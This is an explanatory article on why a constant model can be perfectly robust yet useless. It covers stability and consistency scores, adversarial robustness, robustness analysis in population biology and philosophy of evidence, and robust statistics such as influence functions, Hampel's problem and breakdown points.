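# Why a perfectly robust model can be useless: robustness, accuracy and the trade-off between them

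## The constant model and what robustness and accuracy measure

In statistics and machine learning, a method is robust if its results change little when its circumstances change, such as when the data has a few wrong entries, an image is noisy, or an assumption turns out to be false. Accuracy is the closeness of the results to the truth. Most users want both, but a method can be robust without being accurate. The simplest example is the constant model, which gives the same output whatever the data or input. Its standard form is the zero model, whose parameters (the numbers that training normally adjusts) are all zero. A linear model, for instance, multiplies each feature of an input by a parameter and adds up the products, so with every parameter at zero the sum is zero for every input. Because the output never changes, the model is perfectly robust to changes in the data or input, but its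 output carries no information about them.

Researchers usually make this point in passing. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the rule that outputs 1 for every input as a trivial example of strong robustness, but calls it useless for prediction. Chan made the same point with a rule that always picks class 1 in *Robustness and Accuracy Trade Off* (2020), a lecture at Purdue University. In *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026), Chakraborty, Luo and Barber call an algorithm that always outputs a constant "perfectly stable but statistically meaningless".

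### The terms

An estimator is a rule that turns a data set into a guess at an unknown quantity, such as a country's average income. A classifier is a rule that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. A perturbation is a change made to the data, the input or the assumptions to see whether the output changes. Sensitivity is how much the output changes under a perturbation of a given size.

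None of those definitions involves the truth, whereas error is the gap between the output and the correct answer. An estimator's error varies with the sample, so statisticians average it over all possible samples and call the average the risk. Risk still depends on the truth, which the person choosing an estimator does not know, so statisticians often compare estimators by their worst-case risk, the largest risk over all the situations allowed. For a classifier, the usual risk is the share of inputs it gets wrong.

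Official definitions also separate the two ideas. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, defines accuracy as closeness to the true values and robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. The definition of robustness sets no minimum for that level. A constant classifier that is right on half of all images is still right on half of them after someone adds noise, so it has maintained its level of performance.

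### One hundred ratings

Suppose a pollster picks 100 people at random from a large population and asks each to rate a proposal from -1 (wholly against) to 1 (wholly for). The pollster could estimate the population's mean rating with the sample mean, which is the sum of the ratings divided by 100, or with the zero estimator, which is 0 whatever the ratings are.

One person's rating can change by at most 2, the length of the scale, so the mean of the 100 ratings can change by at most 0.02. The zero estimator does not change at all, so its sensitivity is 0, the lowest possible.

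The risk here is the mean squared error, and θ is the true mean. The sample mean is correct on average, so its mean squared error equals its variance, which is the variance of a single rating divided by 100. Since a rating between -1 and 1 has a square of at most 1, its variance is at most 1 − θ², and the sample mean's error is at most (1 − θ²)/100. Its worst case is a population split evenly between the two extremes, where the error is 0.01, a typical miss of about 0.1. The zero estimator always outputs 0, so its error is always θ². Its worst case is a population in which everyone gives the same extreme rating, where the error is 1.

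Chakraborty and colleagues generalize this to n values within a distance r of zero. The sample mean has a sensitivity of 2r/n and a worst-case error of order r²/n, while the zero estimator has a worst-case error of r². The zero estimator therefore does relatively worse as the sample grows. With r = 1 and 10,000 ratings, the sample mean's worst-case error drops to 0.0001 and the zero estimator's is still 1.

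Zero has the smaller error in some region. If every rating is either -1 or +1, as in a yes-or-no vote, the variance of a rating is exactly 1 − θ².

| True mean θ | Share voting yes | Error of the sample mean | Error of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.0075 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 1.0000 |

The zero estimator has the smaller error when θ² < (1 − θ²)/100, that is, when θ is within 1/√101, or just under 0.1, of zero. In a near-tie, ignoring all 100 voters gives a smaller expected error than counting them. This region shrinks if people's ratings bunch together. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the sample mean typically misses by 0.01, and the zero estimator has the smaller error only when θ is within 0.01 of zero. A pollster who had good reason beforehand to expect a near-tie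 could defend the zero estimator. The defence would rest on that expectation and not on the estimator's insensitivity, because an estimator that always reported 0.7 would be just as insensitive.

### Three things that can change

So far, the perturbation has been to the training data, the 100 ratings. Statistical stability means low sensitivity to replacing or deleting one rating.

Insensitivity to the training data and insensitivity to the input at the time of use are separate properties. Suppose the pollster now labels newcomers "keen" if their rating exceeds the estimated mean and "cool" otherwise. With an estimated mean of 0.5, a newcomer at 0.51 counts as keen, but a recording error that turns 0.51 into 0.49 reverses the label. The zero estimator keeps the threshold at 0 whatever the 100 ratings were, but an equally small error can still reverse the label of a newcomer at 0.01. Only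 a constant classifier, such as one that labels everybody "keen", is completely insensitive to both. Much of the work on image classifiers concerns changes to the input, in particular adversarial perturbations, which are small changes, within a set radius, that an attacker chooses to cause the largest error. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) uses the common example of a small sticker on a stop sign that leads a model to classify it as a speed limit sign.

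The assumptions behind the calculation can fail too. The figure of 0.01 relied on 100 independent picks. Suppose the sample is, by mistake, one person's vote copied 100 times. The sample mean's error then rises from (1 − θ²)/100 to 1 − θ², which can be as large as 1, and zero has the smaller error whenever θ lies within about 0.71 of zero. Or suppose someone enters one rating as 1000. The sample mean moves by about 10, far outside the range from -1 to 1. Neither failure changes the zero estimator's error. This is an advantage if an analyst has serious doubts about the data, but that error can still be as large as 1.

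### Why scores of agreement favour every constant

Any constant estimator would match the zero estimator's perfect sensitivity score. The same is true of any score that depends only on the difference between a model's outputs before and after a perturbation. If a model always outputs c, that difference is c − c = 0 for every perturbation. An estimator that always reported 40, an impossible mean for these ratings, would therefore also score perfectly. The calculation doesn't use the true mean, so no error, however large, can lower the score.

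Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020), in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, proved this for a wide family of scores for classifiers. They let ρ(x) be the probability that a random perturbation of the input x leaves the classifier's output the same, and define the score as

$$R = \int H(\rho(x))\,G(x)\,dx,$$

where H is any increasing function and G gives some inputs more weight than others. For a constant classifier ρ(x) is 1 at every x, so H(ρ(x)) is as large as it can be everywhere, and R is at its maximum whatever the choice of H, G and perturbations. One variant restricts the perturbations to those that leave the correct class unchanged. True labels then do enter the calculation, but only to select the perturbations. The formula still compares outputs with each other, and constants still get the maximum. Tibo and colleagues do not regard this as a defect. They adopt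 it as a postulate, on the ground that robustness and accuracy are separate objectives and a clean definition of one should not contain the other.

That definition is reasonable as long as nobody reads the score as a measure of quality. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how language models' training data shapes their answers, uses a score of this kind. It collects 11 answers to each multiple-choice question and measures consistency as the share that goes to the most frequent one. The paper states that this measure is independent of correctness, so a model that always picked option A would score a perfect 1. Real models can come close to this behavior on particular questions. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) put 200 medical questions to Gemma 2, an older small model from Google, in five phrasings each. On 77 of them (38.5%), the model chose the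 same wrong option all five times. Gemma 2 is not a constant model, since its answers vary from one question to the next, but it would get a perfect consistency score on those 77 questions despite answering them all incorrectly.

A stricter requirement is that a classifier keep its output under every perturbation up to some fixed size, at every possible input. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that when inputs are made of real numbers, only constant classifiers meet this requirement, however small the fixed size. For example, a classifier might label the newcomers' ratings "cool" at one end of the range from -1 to 1 and "keen" at the other. If we move from one end to the other in steps smaller than the permitted perturbation, the label must change between two neighbouring steps, so a permitted perturbation can reverse it there. Hornischer reaches the same conclusion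 when only realistic inputs count, as long as any realistic input can be changed gradually into any other through realistic inputs.

The solution is to weaken the robustness requirement. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* describes classifiers that flag inputs for which they cannot guarantee a stable output. Hornischer considers letting the permitted perturbation size vary from input to input. This allows useful classifiers again, but Hornischer thinks it guarantees too little and finds a probabilistic version of the requirement more promising.

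### Changes that should move the answer

In the vote example, 75 people are in favour and 25 against, so the sample mean is 0.5, and the true mean is also 0.5. If someone tampers with the ballots and switches ten votes from in favour to against, the sample mean falls to 0.3. Opinion in the population has not changed, so the estimate should not change either, and the zero estimator still reports 0. It is still further from the truth than the sample mean, with an error of 0.5 against 0.2, and the tamperer would have to switch 25 votes to make the sample mean equally wrong. Now suppose that nobody tampers, but the population changes its mind and the true mean drops to -0.5. A fresh sample mean will fall to somewhere near -0.5, as it should, while the zero estimator will still report 0. Because its estimate never changes, tampering cannot affect it, but it also misses every change in opinion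 and is correct only if opinion happens to be evenly split.

Sensitivity treats both movements of the sample mean alike, and the data can't always distinguish them. For example, 50 votes on each side might come from an honest sample of an evenly divided population, or from a population with a mean of 0.5 after someone has flipped 25 votes. No estimator can be right in both cases, because the ballots are identical. Choosing between them requires an outside assumption about how much tampering is plausible.

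For classifiers, the matching distinction is between perturbations that leave the correct class unchanged and perturbations that change it. When the correct class is unchanged, consistent outputs do limit how far accuracy can fall. Tibo and colleagues show that if a classifier has accuracy α and its output changes under a share δ of such perturbations, its accuracy on the perturbed inputs is at least α − δ. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and keeps its output 95% of the time will be right on at least 85% of perturbed inputs. A constant classifier that is right 50% of the time stays at 50%, because its output never changes. If some perturbations change the correct class, the guaranteed accuracy falls further by the share that do.

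Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that deep networks are too sensitive to changes irrelevant to their task and also too insensitive to a wide range of relevant ones. Reducing the first fault can worsen the second. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports an experiment in which images of handwritten digits were altered until people read a different digit, while the model's output stayed the same. The more robust a model was in the ordinary sense, the more often it disagreed with people about these images.

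Language models have shown something similar. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six leading mid-2025 models edited versions of 50 programming problems and ran the resulting code against the original tests. After heavy deletion of the problem text, 85% of the programs still passed. Some of that tolerance is legitimate, because a descriptive function name still identified the task. When they masked the name, the median pass rate after the heaviest deletion fell to 65%. When they instead swapped a single decisive word, such as "max" for "min", the old program became the wrong answer, but only 54% of the programs stopped passing the old tests. Even that figure probably overstates how often the models followed the change, since a program can also fail the old tests because it is broken, and the models already failed roughly 8 to 15% of the problems before any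 edit.

A constant model scores poorly on a test that includes both kinds of change and checks the answers. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 variants, using seven families of edits. Six families preserve the answer, and the seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response is to say so. The stability score gives credit only for correct responses, with more weight where the edit changed more of the text. A model that always output 12 would earn credit only on problems whose answer is 12, and a model that always refused would do well on the seventh family but fail the other six. None of the four models tested, all now dated, did well on both the answer-preserving edits and the unanswerable problems. They tended to calculate an answer even when the premise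 was impossible.

### Where the views part

Researchers agree that the constant model is poor in cases like these, but they deal with it differently. Some compare only estimators that shift with the data, so that adding 0.1 to every rating must add 0.1 to the estimate. This rules out the estimator that always returns zero. Chakraborty and colleagues keep that estimator in the comparison, set a required level of stability, and look for the smallest worst-case risk that any estimator can reach at that level. Others count a lack of robustness as error, scoring a classifier by the share of inputs it gets right under every allowed perturbation. A constant model is then scored in the same way as any other, and occasionally it gets the highest score.

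The other dispute is whether an accurate model must lose some accuracy to become more robust. The constant model does not settle this, because it is only an example of robustness without accuracy. Chan taught that the trade-off is natural. NIST says only that the two can be in tension, and Tibo and colleagues explicitly warn, alongside their postulate, that separate objectives need not conflict.

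## When robustness counts as evidence of truth

Scientists also call a result robust when several different methods arrive at it. This differs from the robustness of a constant model, which is a single method that gives the same output for every input. Agreement between methods can be good evidence that a result is true. But constant models that all output the same number also agree perfectly, so the argument from agreement needs a condition that excludes them.

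### Results that several models share

The best-known defence of this idea is *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). A faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Every usable model therefore contains false simplifications, and its results may depend on them. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If all the models lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

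Levins's example is the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches, or tolerance for a wide range of conditions. One model allows only two environments and gives all types of organism tolerance curves that differ only in where they peak. Another allows a continuous range of environments and lets the curve take any shape with a fixed area under it, so a population can do better in one environment only by doing worse in others. A third adds simple genetics. The models are unrealistic in different ways, but all three support the claim.

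Levins contrasts this with the claim that species with a high growth rate have smaller average populations. That claim follows from a standard equation in which a population x grows at the rate rx(K − x)/K, where r is the species' intrinsic growth rate and K is the number the environment can support. A high r also speeds up the crash whenever the population exceeds K, an unintended effect of how r is defined. Subtracting a term px for deaths from outside predators can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), so with K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 500 to 800. Levins concludes that the claim is too fragile to assert as a biological fact.

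### Independent ways of detecting something

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher of science Wimsatt (1981) extended the argument to measurements, experiments and the senses. We trust that a table is real partly because sight and touch put its edges in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. If m methods each have a probability p of going wrong, independently of the others, they all go wrong together with probability p<sup>m</sup>. Three methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only 0.1% of the time. A single chain of reasoning, by contrast, becomes less reliable with each added step, because every step has to hold. A chain of ten steps that each fail 10% of the time holds only about 35% of the time.

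Agreement among models is evidence of truth only to the extent that the models are independent, and Wimsatt describes a case in which they were not. Group selection is natural selection acting on whole groups of organisms, and by the late 1970s biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of it. Almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles in which group selection outweighed individual selection acting in the opposite direction. When Wade went back to the models, he found five recurring assumptions, all of them unrealistic and each of which weakened group selection. Every model included at least three of these assumptions, and five models included all five. The agreement had looked impressive because the modelers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, but much of it resulted from the mistakes their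 models shared.

### The objection about shared assumptions

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) attacked Levins's method on logical grounds. If we know that one of several models is true, whatever they all imply is also true. But modelers use the method when they know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, and in those cases the models may all imply something false. Orzack and Sober also argued that Levins's models cannot be independent, because the method requires them to share a biological assumption, and their agreement may just reflect that assumption. Finally, they took Levins to be offering a way to confirm claims about nature without observing it.

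Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that the models share an assumption on purpose. Call the shared core C, the various simplifications V₁, V₂ and so on, and the result R. If C implies R when combined with V₁, and also when combined with V₂, and so on down the list, then

$$C \text{ and } (V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } \dots) \Rightarrow R.$$

If the list covers every possibility, C implies R on its own. Real lists rarely do, but the wider the range they cover, the more reason we have to think that R follows from C. Levins agreed that observation is also necessary. Biologists use it to choose the core and to test its predictions.

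This answers the charge of circularity well, but it makes the method more modest than the slogan about lies suggests. Agreement among models helps to show what follows from their shared core, but not that the core is true. The group selection models shared their unrealistic assumptions, so a thirteenth model with the same assumptions would have added no evidence that their conclusion was true.

According to Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, Orzack and Sober also complained that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition". Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, tries to supply one. For Weisberg a robust theorem is a conditional statement: other things being equal, if a certain structure is present, a certain result follows. The main example is the Volterra principle, which comes from a simple model of V prey and P predators:

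$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP.$$

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is the rate at which they turn the catch into offspring. Over time the prey average m/(ab) and the predators r/a. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it increases the average number of prey, which is the opposite of what a farmer wants if the prey are the pest. For example, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, if spraying lowers r from 1 to 0.8 and raises m from 0.5 to 0.7, the average number of predators falls from 100 to 80 and the average number of prey rises from 500 to 700.

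Limiting the prey to what their habitat can support removes some features of this model, such as its endless regular cycles, but the Volterra principle still holds. With a limit of 2,000 prey, the same spraying cuts the number of predators per prey animal from 0.15 to about 0.07. Weisberg reports that the principle also holds in a model in which predators can become full.

Weisberg agrees with Orzack and Sober that comparing models does not itself confirm anything about nature. It shows a mathematical link between structure and result. Our confidence that such equations can describe real populations comes from their earlier successes, which Weisberg calls low-level confirmation. To apply the principle to a particular field, someone must still argue that the structure is present there and that nothing else interferes. Weisberg does suggest, as a shortcut, that if a sufficiently varied set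 of models all contain the structure, the real system very likely has it too. That seems too generous given the group-selection case, where models from biologists with opposing views shared a good deal of structure that the beetles lacked.

### Which differences between methods matter

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that probabilistic independence is the wrong requirement. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* jiggling in water. He wondered whether the grains' unusual size and shape explained the motion, so he tried other pollens, and they moved too. The two experiments were far from independent. They used the same liquid and much the same setup, so anything that made one misleading would probably have made the other misleading too. The second was still worth doing because it ruled out one explanation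 of the first result.

Brown then tested powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and found the same motion, which ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause. Later experimenters changed the container, the liquid and the lighting. After reviewing these experiments, the physicist Jean Perrin concluded that the motion must come from movements inside the liquid, as Einstein's molecular theory of 1905 implied.

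On Schupbach's account, a new method adds useful diversity if the favored explanation strongly predicts the same result as before and some surviving rival strongly predicts a different one. Suppose that after the pollen experiments an observer assigns a probability of 20% to movements in the liquid, 50% to a vital force and 30% to all other explanations. Powdered stone then moves as well. The probability of a vital force drops to about zero, and if the other explanations all predicted the motion equally well, the probability of movements in the liquid rises to 40%. The increase is large because the eliminated rival was plausible. Testing another pollen would have raised the probability very little, since hardly any remaining explanation predicts that the pollen would stay still.

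Schupbach intends the account to cover models as well as experiments, but *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) argues that it has limits when applied to models. One difficulty is that a model without a particular simplification can only rule out that simplification as the reason the models agree. Any assumption that all the available models share could still explain their agreement.

### Why a constant output is no evidence

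Schupbach's condition cannot hold for a method that gives the same result whatever the truth is, since no rival could then predict a different one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

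The left side is the odds on H after seeing E, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the probability of E if H is true divided by the probability of E if H is false. If a model always outputs c, the probability of seeing c is 1 whether or not H is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose an engineer checks three gauges to find out whether the pressure in a boiler is too high. A working gauge reads "high" 80% of the time when the pressure is too high and 20% of the time when it is normal, so one such reading has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the gauges err independently at any given pressure, the ratios multiply, and three "high" readings have a ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The same readings are much weaker evidence if all three gauges display the signal of one sensor, and they are no evidence if the gauges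 are stuck on "high".

| Three gauges, all reading "high" | Probability if pressure is high | Probability if pressure is normal | Likelihood ratio | Engineer's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 | 94% |
| Sharing one sensor | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| Stuck on "high" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

The engineer sees the same three dials in every row. Agreement is evidence only if the methods could have disagreed, and it is stronger evidence the more likely they were to disagree if the hypothesis were false. This is also a reason to be careful when a language model gives the same answer to five phrasings of a question. The answers all come from one model with one set of training data, so they are closer to three dials on one sensor than to three separate gauges.

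Suppose there is a 5% chance, whatever the pressure, that a common fault has stuck all the gauges on "high". The ratio for three readings of "high" then drops from 64 to about 9. It eventually falls further as more gauges are added, and is about 1.2 for twenty readings of "high". Twenty working gauges of this quality would all read "high" only about 1% of the time even at high pressure, so if they do, a fault is the more likely explanation.

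The engineer can resolve the doubt by changing the pressure and seeing whether the needles move. Psychologists have a similar check, discriminant validity, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Wimsatt reads it as a guard against tests that agree only because they are insensitive to what they are supposed to measure. Following the philosopher Clark Glymour, he also holds that data test a hypothesis only if they could have produced contradictory values for some quantity in it. A constant model fails both checks because its output is the same whatever the input.

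### Beliefs that track the truth

A stuck gauge can still be right. If the pressure really is high, an engineer who trusts a gauge stuck on "high" has a true belief, but most people would hesitate to call it knowledge. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave an account of why in a 1981 book. According to the abridged version, Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a person S knows a claim p when four conditions hold:

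1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe it.
4. If circumstances were slightly different but p were still true, S would still believe it.

The last two conditions concern only situations close to the actual one. Nozick says a belief that meets them tracks the truth. The engineer's belief meets the fourth condition, because the gauge would read "high" at any high pressure, but it fails the third, because the gauge would also read "high" at normal pressure.

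The fourth condition requires a kind of robustness. In one of Nozick's examples, taken from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, someone kills a dictator, the newspapers report it, and then all the media falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick denies that this is knowledge, because the person would have given up the belief after hearing the denials. So a belief should survive misleading changes in the evidence and disappear when the facts change. Nozick calls a belief that does both "sensitive to the truth". Likewise, an estimate should withstand tampered ballots but follow a change in public opinion. Sensitivity in Nozick's sense is a merit, whereas an estimator's sensitivity to perturbations also includes unwarranted movements.

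The conditions need one repair, which Baumann's *Is Knowledge Safe?* explains with an example from Nozick. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill or dead, her family would tell her that he was fine, and she would believe them. She seems to know that he is well, even though she would still believe it if it were false. Nozick's solution is to hold her method fixed. If she looked at him and he were ill, she would not come to believe that he was well. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, a later defence of the approach, requires that a person's reasons for a belief would not hold if the belief were false. Both versions apply the requirement to the gauge rather than to the engineer's confidence in it.

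A standard objection to Nozick's third condition is that it allows someone to know one claim, see that a second follows from it, and still not know the second. Suppose you are reading a book. If you were not, you would probably be doing something else and would not believe that you were reading, so you can know that you are. It follows that you are not floating in a tank while scientists feed you the illusion of reading. But if you were in the tank, you would still believe that you were not, so by the third condition you do not know that you are outside it. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and it is a serious problem for the condition as a definition of knowledge. It does not affect the argument about evidence, because if the tank would produce exactly the same experience as a real book, that experience has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two and cannot help anyone tell them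 apart.

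## Robust statistics: comparing only estimators that follow the data

Robust statistics is the study of estimators for data that may contain errors or may not fit the assumed model. Statisticians in this field seldom argue about the constant model, because they compare robustness only among estimators that follow the data in some precise sense, and the constant model does not.

The difficulty is finding a requirement that excludes constant estimators but keeps good ones. Fisher consistency works well when only a little of the data is bad. Equivariance also works when much of the data is bad, but in some problems it does not exclude constant estimators.

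### The effect of a few bad values

Suppose a very large data set has distribution F, and write T(F) for an estimator's output on it. Now mix in a small share t of bad values, all equal to x. The influence function is the change in the estimate per unit of bad data, as that share shrinks to zero:

$$IF(x) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T(G_t) - T(F)}{t}.$$

Here G<sub>t</sub> is the mixed distribution, which has a share t of its weight on x and spreads the rest as F does.

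For data from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the influence function of the mean is x. If 1% of the values are wrongly recorded as 50, the mean moves by 0.5, and if they are recorded as 5,000, it moves by 50. The influence function of the median is about 1.25 when x is above the median and -1.25 when x is below it, so the same 1% of bad values moves the median by about 0.013 in both cases. The influence function of the zero estimator is 0 everywhere.

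The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all x. It is infinite for the mean, about 1.25 for the median and 0 for the zero estimator, so ranking estimators by this number alone would again put the constants first.

Requiring Fisher consistency prevents this. An estimator T is Fisher consistent if it returns the true parameter when it gets the whole population instead of a sample. That means T(F<sub>θ</sub>) = θ for every θ the model allows, where F<sub>θ</sub> is the distribution with true parameter θ. For normal data with centre θ, both the mean and the median meet this condition. The zero estimator fails it because it returns 0 for every population, even when θ is not 0.

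### Hampel's problem

In a doctoral thesis of the late 1960s, the statistician Frank Hampel asked how accurate an estimator can be on clean data if its gross-error sensitivity has to stay below a chosen limit. *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015), a set of course notes from the University of British Columbia, works out the answer for the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The notes consider M-estimators, a family that includes the mean and the median. An M-estimator is the number t that solves

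$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(x_i - t) = 0,$$

where ψ is a non-decreasing function that sets how hard each value pulls on the estimate. If ψ(z) = z, distant values pull harder and the solution is the mean. If ψ(z) is 1 for positive z and -1 for negative z, every value pulls equally hard and the solution is the median.

Multiplying ψ by a constant doesn't change the solution, so we can scale ψ until it equals the influence function. Hampel's problem then becomes

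$$\text{minimize } E[\psi(Z)^2] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[Z\psi(Z)] = 1 \ \text{ and } \ |\psi(z)| \le K \text{ for all } z,$$

where Z is a standard normal variable and K is the limit on sensitivity. In large samples, E[ψ(Z)²] is the variance of the estimate multiplied by the sample size n. The condition E[Zψ(Z)] = 1 is Fisher consistency on a small scale. It means that when the true centre moves by a small amount, the estimate moves by the same amount.

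If we dropped that condition, the solution would be ψ = 0, which gives a variance of 0 and respects every limit K. This is the influence function of the zero estimator and of every other constant. The condition excludes it, because E[Zψ(Z)] would be 0 instead of 1. It also sets a minimum for the sensitivity of everything that remains. Since ψ is never larger than K in size,

$$1 = E[Z\psi(Z)] \le K \, E|Z| = K\sqrt{2/\pi},$$

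so K must be at least √(π/2), or about 1.25. The median reaches this minimum, and no M-estimator that follows the data can go below it.

For any higher limit, the best estimator is one that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. It treats values within c standard deviations of the estimate as the mean does, and counts every value further away as if it were exactly c standard deviations away. A small c makes it behave like the median and a large c like the mean, and each limit K corresponds to one c.

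Clipping distant values causes no bias here because the normal distribution is symmetric. With a skewed distribution, it would cut more from one side than the other. *Optimal robust estimators for families of distributions on the integers* (2019) covers such cases and subtracts a correction before clipping, chosen to make the estimator Fisher consistent again. The paper also describes the reverse problem of minimizing the sensitivity under a limit on the variance. The solutions have the same form, and a constant would again be optimal without the consistency condition.

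### What robustness costs on clean data

An estimator's efficiency is the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can reach, divided by the estimator's own variance. On clean normal data, the mean has the lowest variance, 1/n. According to the formulas in the course notes, the median's variance is π/2 times as large, so its efficiency is about 64%. Huber's estimator reaches 95% efficiency at the usual tuning, c = 1.345.

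| Estimator | Gross-error sensitivity | Variance × n | Efficiency | Values needed to match a mean of 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | 1 | 100% | 100 |
| Huber, c = 1.345 | 1.64 | 1.05 | 95% | 105 |
| Median | 1.25 | 1.57 | 64% | 157 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | not comparable | no number is enough |

Efficiency can be expressed as a sample size. The median of 100 clean values is as precise as the mean of 64, so using the median is equivalent to discarding 36 values. With Huber's estimator, the loss is about 5. The zero estimator's variance of 0 can't be compared with these figures, because variance measures error only for an estimator that is right on average.

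Those 5 values buy a good deal of protection. Suppose that a share ε of the data comes from some other distribution with the same centre and a symmetric shape. The course notes show that the variance, again multiplied by n, can then rise to at most

$$\frac{V}{1-\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon\,\gamma^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2},$$

where V is the figure for clean data and γ is the gross-error sensitivity. With 5% of such data, the limit is about 1.26 for Huber's estimator and 1.74 for the median, while the mean has no limit at all.

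Which estimator counts as robust depends on the perturbation. *Optimal tradeoffs between variance and sensitivity, via Hellinger–Kantorovich geometry* (Jaffe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies tiny shifts in every value at once, such as rounding errors. The median of 101 measurements is the middle one, so it takes on that measurement's whole rounding error, whereas the mean averages the errors of all 101. For data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the median has the lowest variance in large samples and the mean has the lowest sensitivity, the reverse of their usual roles. The paper's main results compare only unbiased estimators, which are right on average whatever the truth is. Like Fisher consistency in Hampel's problem, this restriction excludes the zero estimator, which also has zero variance and zero sensitivity in the paper's sense.

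### How much bad data an estimator can take

The influence function describes only the effect of a tiny share of bad data. For larger shares, statisticians use the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far. One bad value can push the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean of n values has a breakdown point of 1/n. The median of 100 values stays within the range of the good values until 50 of the 100 are bad, and in general its breakdown point is about 1/2. No amount of bad data moves a constant estimator, so by convention its breakdown point is 1, the highest possible.

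In *Breakdown and Groups*, Davies and Gather (2005) asked when it is useful to compare estimators by this number. The journal published the paper with six replies, all titled *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), from Hampel, Rousseeuw, Tyler, Oja, Xuming He, and Genton and Lucas.

Hampel, who introduced the breakdown point, meant it as a companion to the influence function. Multiplying the influence function by the share of bad data gives a linear prediction of the damage, and the breakdown point indicates how large that share can be before the prediction becomes unreliable. Hampel's rule of thumb is that the prediction is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable a little beyond half of it. The median has a breakdown point of 50%. For normal data with 12.5% bad data, the predicted maximum shift in the median is 0.16 standard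 deviations, and the true maximum is 0.18. With 25% bad data, the figures are 0.31 and 0.43.

The definition requires the estimate to shift without limit, which makes it awkward for a ballot, where each vote is -1 or 1 and even the mean can't leave that range. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) instead measures the share of the data someone must change to move an estimate by a fixed amount. In the earlier example of 100 votes, moving the mean by 0.2 takes ten switched votes, or 10%. This measure is more informative than the classical one, but an estimator that always returns the same value still gets a perfect score.

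### Why the limit is one half

Statisticians call an estimator translation equivariant if it shifts with the data, as the mean and the median do. Davies and Gather show that no translation-equivariant estimator can have a breakdown point above 1/2, apart from rounding when the number of values is odd.

One of their samples, made up of three values and three shifted copies, illustrates the proof. Suppose the clean data is 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3. One vandal adds 1,000 to the last three values, and another subtracts 1,000 from the first three.

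| Sample | First three values | Last three values |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 | 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 |
| Raised | 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 | 1001.5, 1001.8, 1001.3 |
| Lowered | -998.5, -998.2, -998.7 | 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 |

Each vandal changed three of the six values. The raised sample is the lowered sample with 1,000 added to every value, so an equivariant estimator must give two answers exactly 1,000 apart. At least one of them must be 500 or more from the clean estimate. The vandals could have used any number instead of 1,000, so corrupting half of the data can push the estimate arbitrarily far. Oja gives this argument in one line of algebra for any sample of even size, with or without repeated values.

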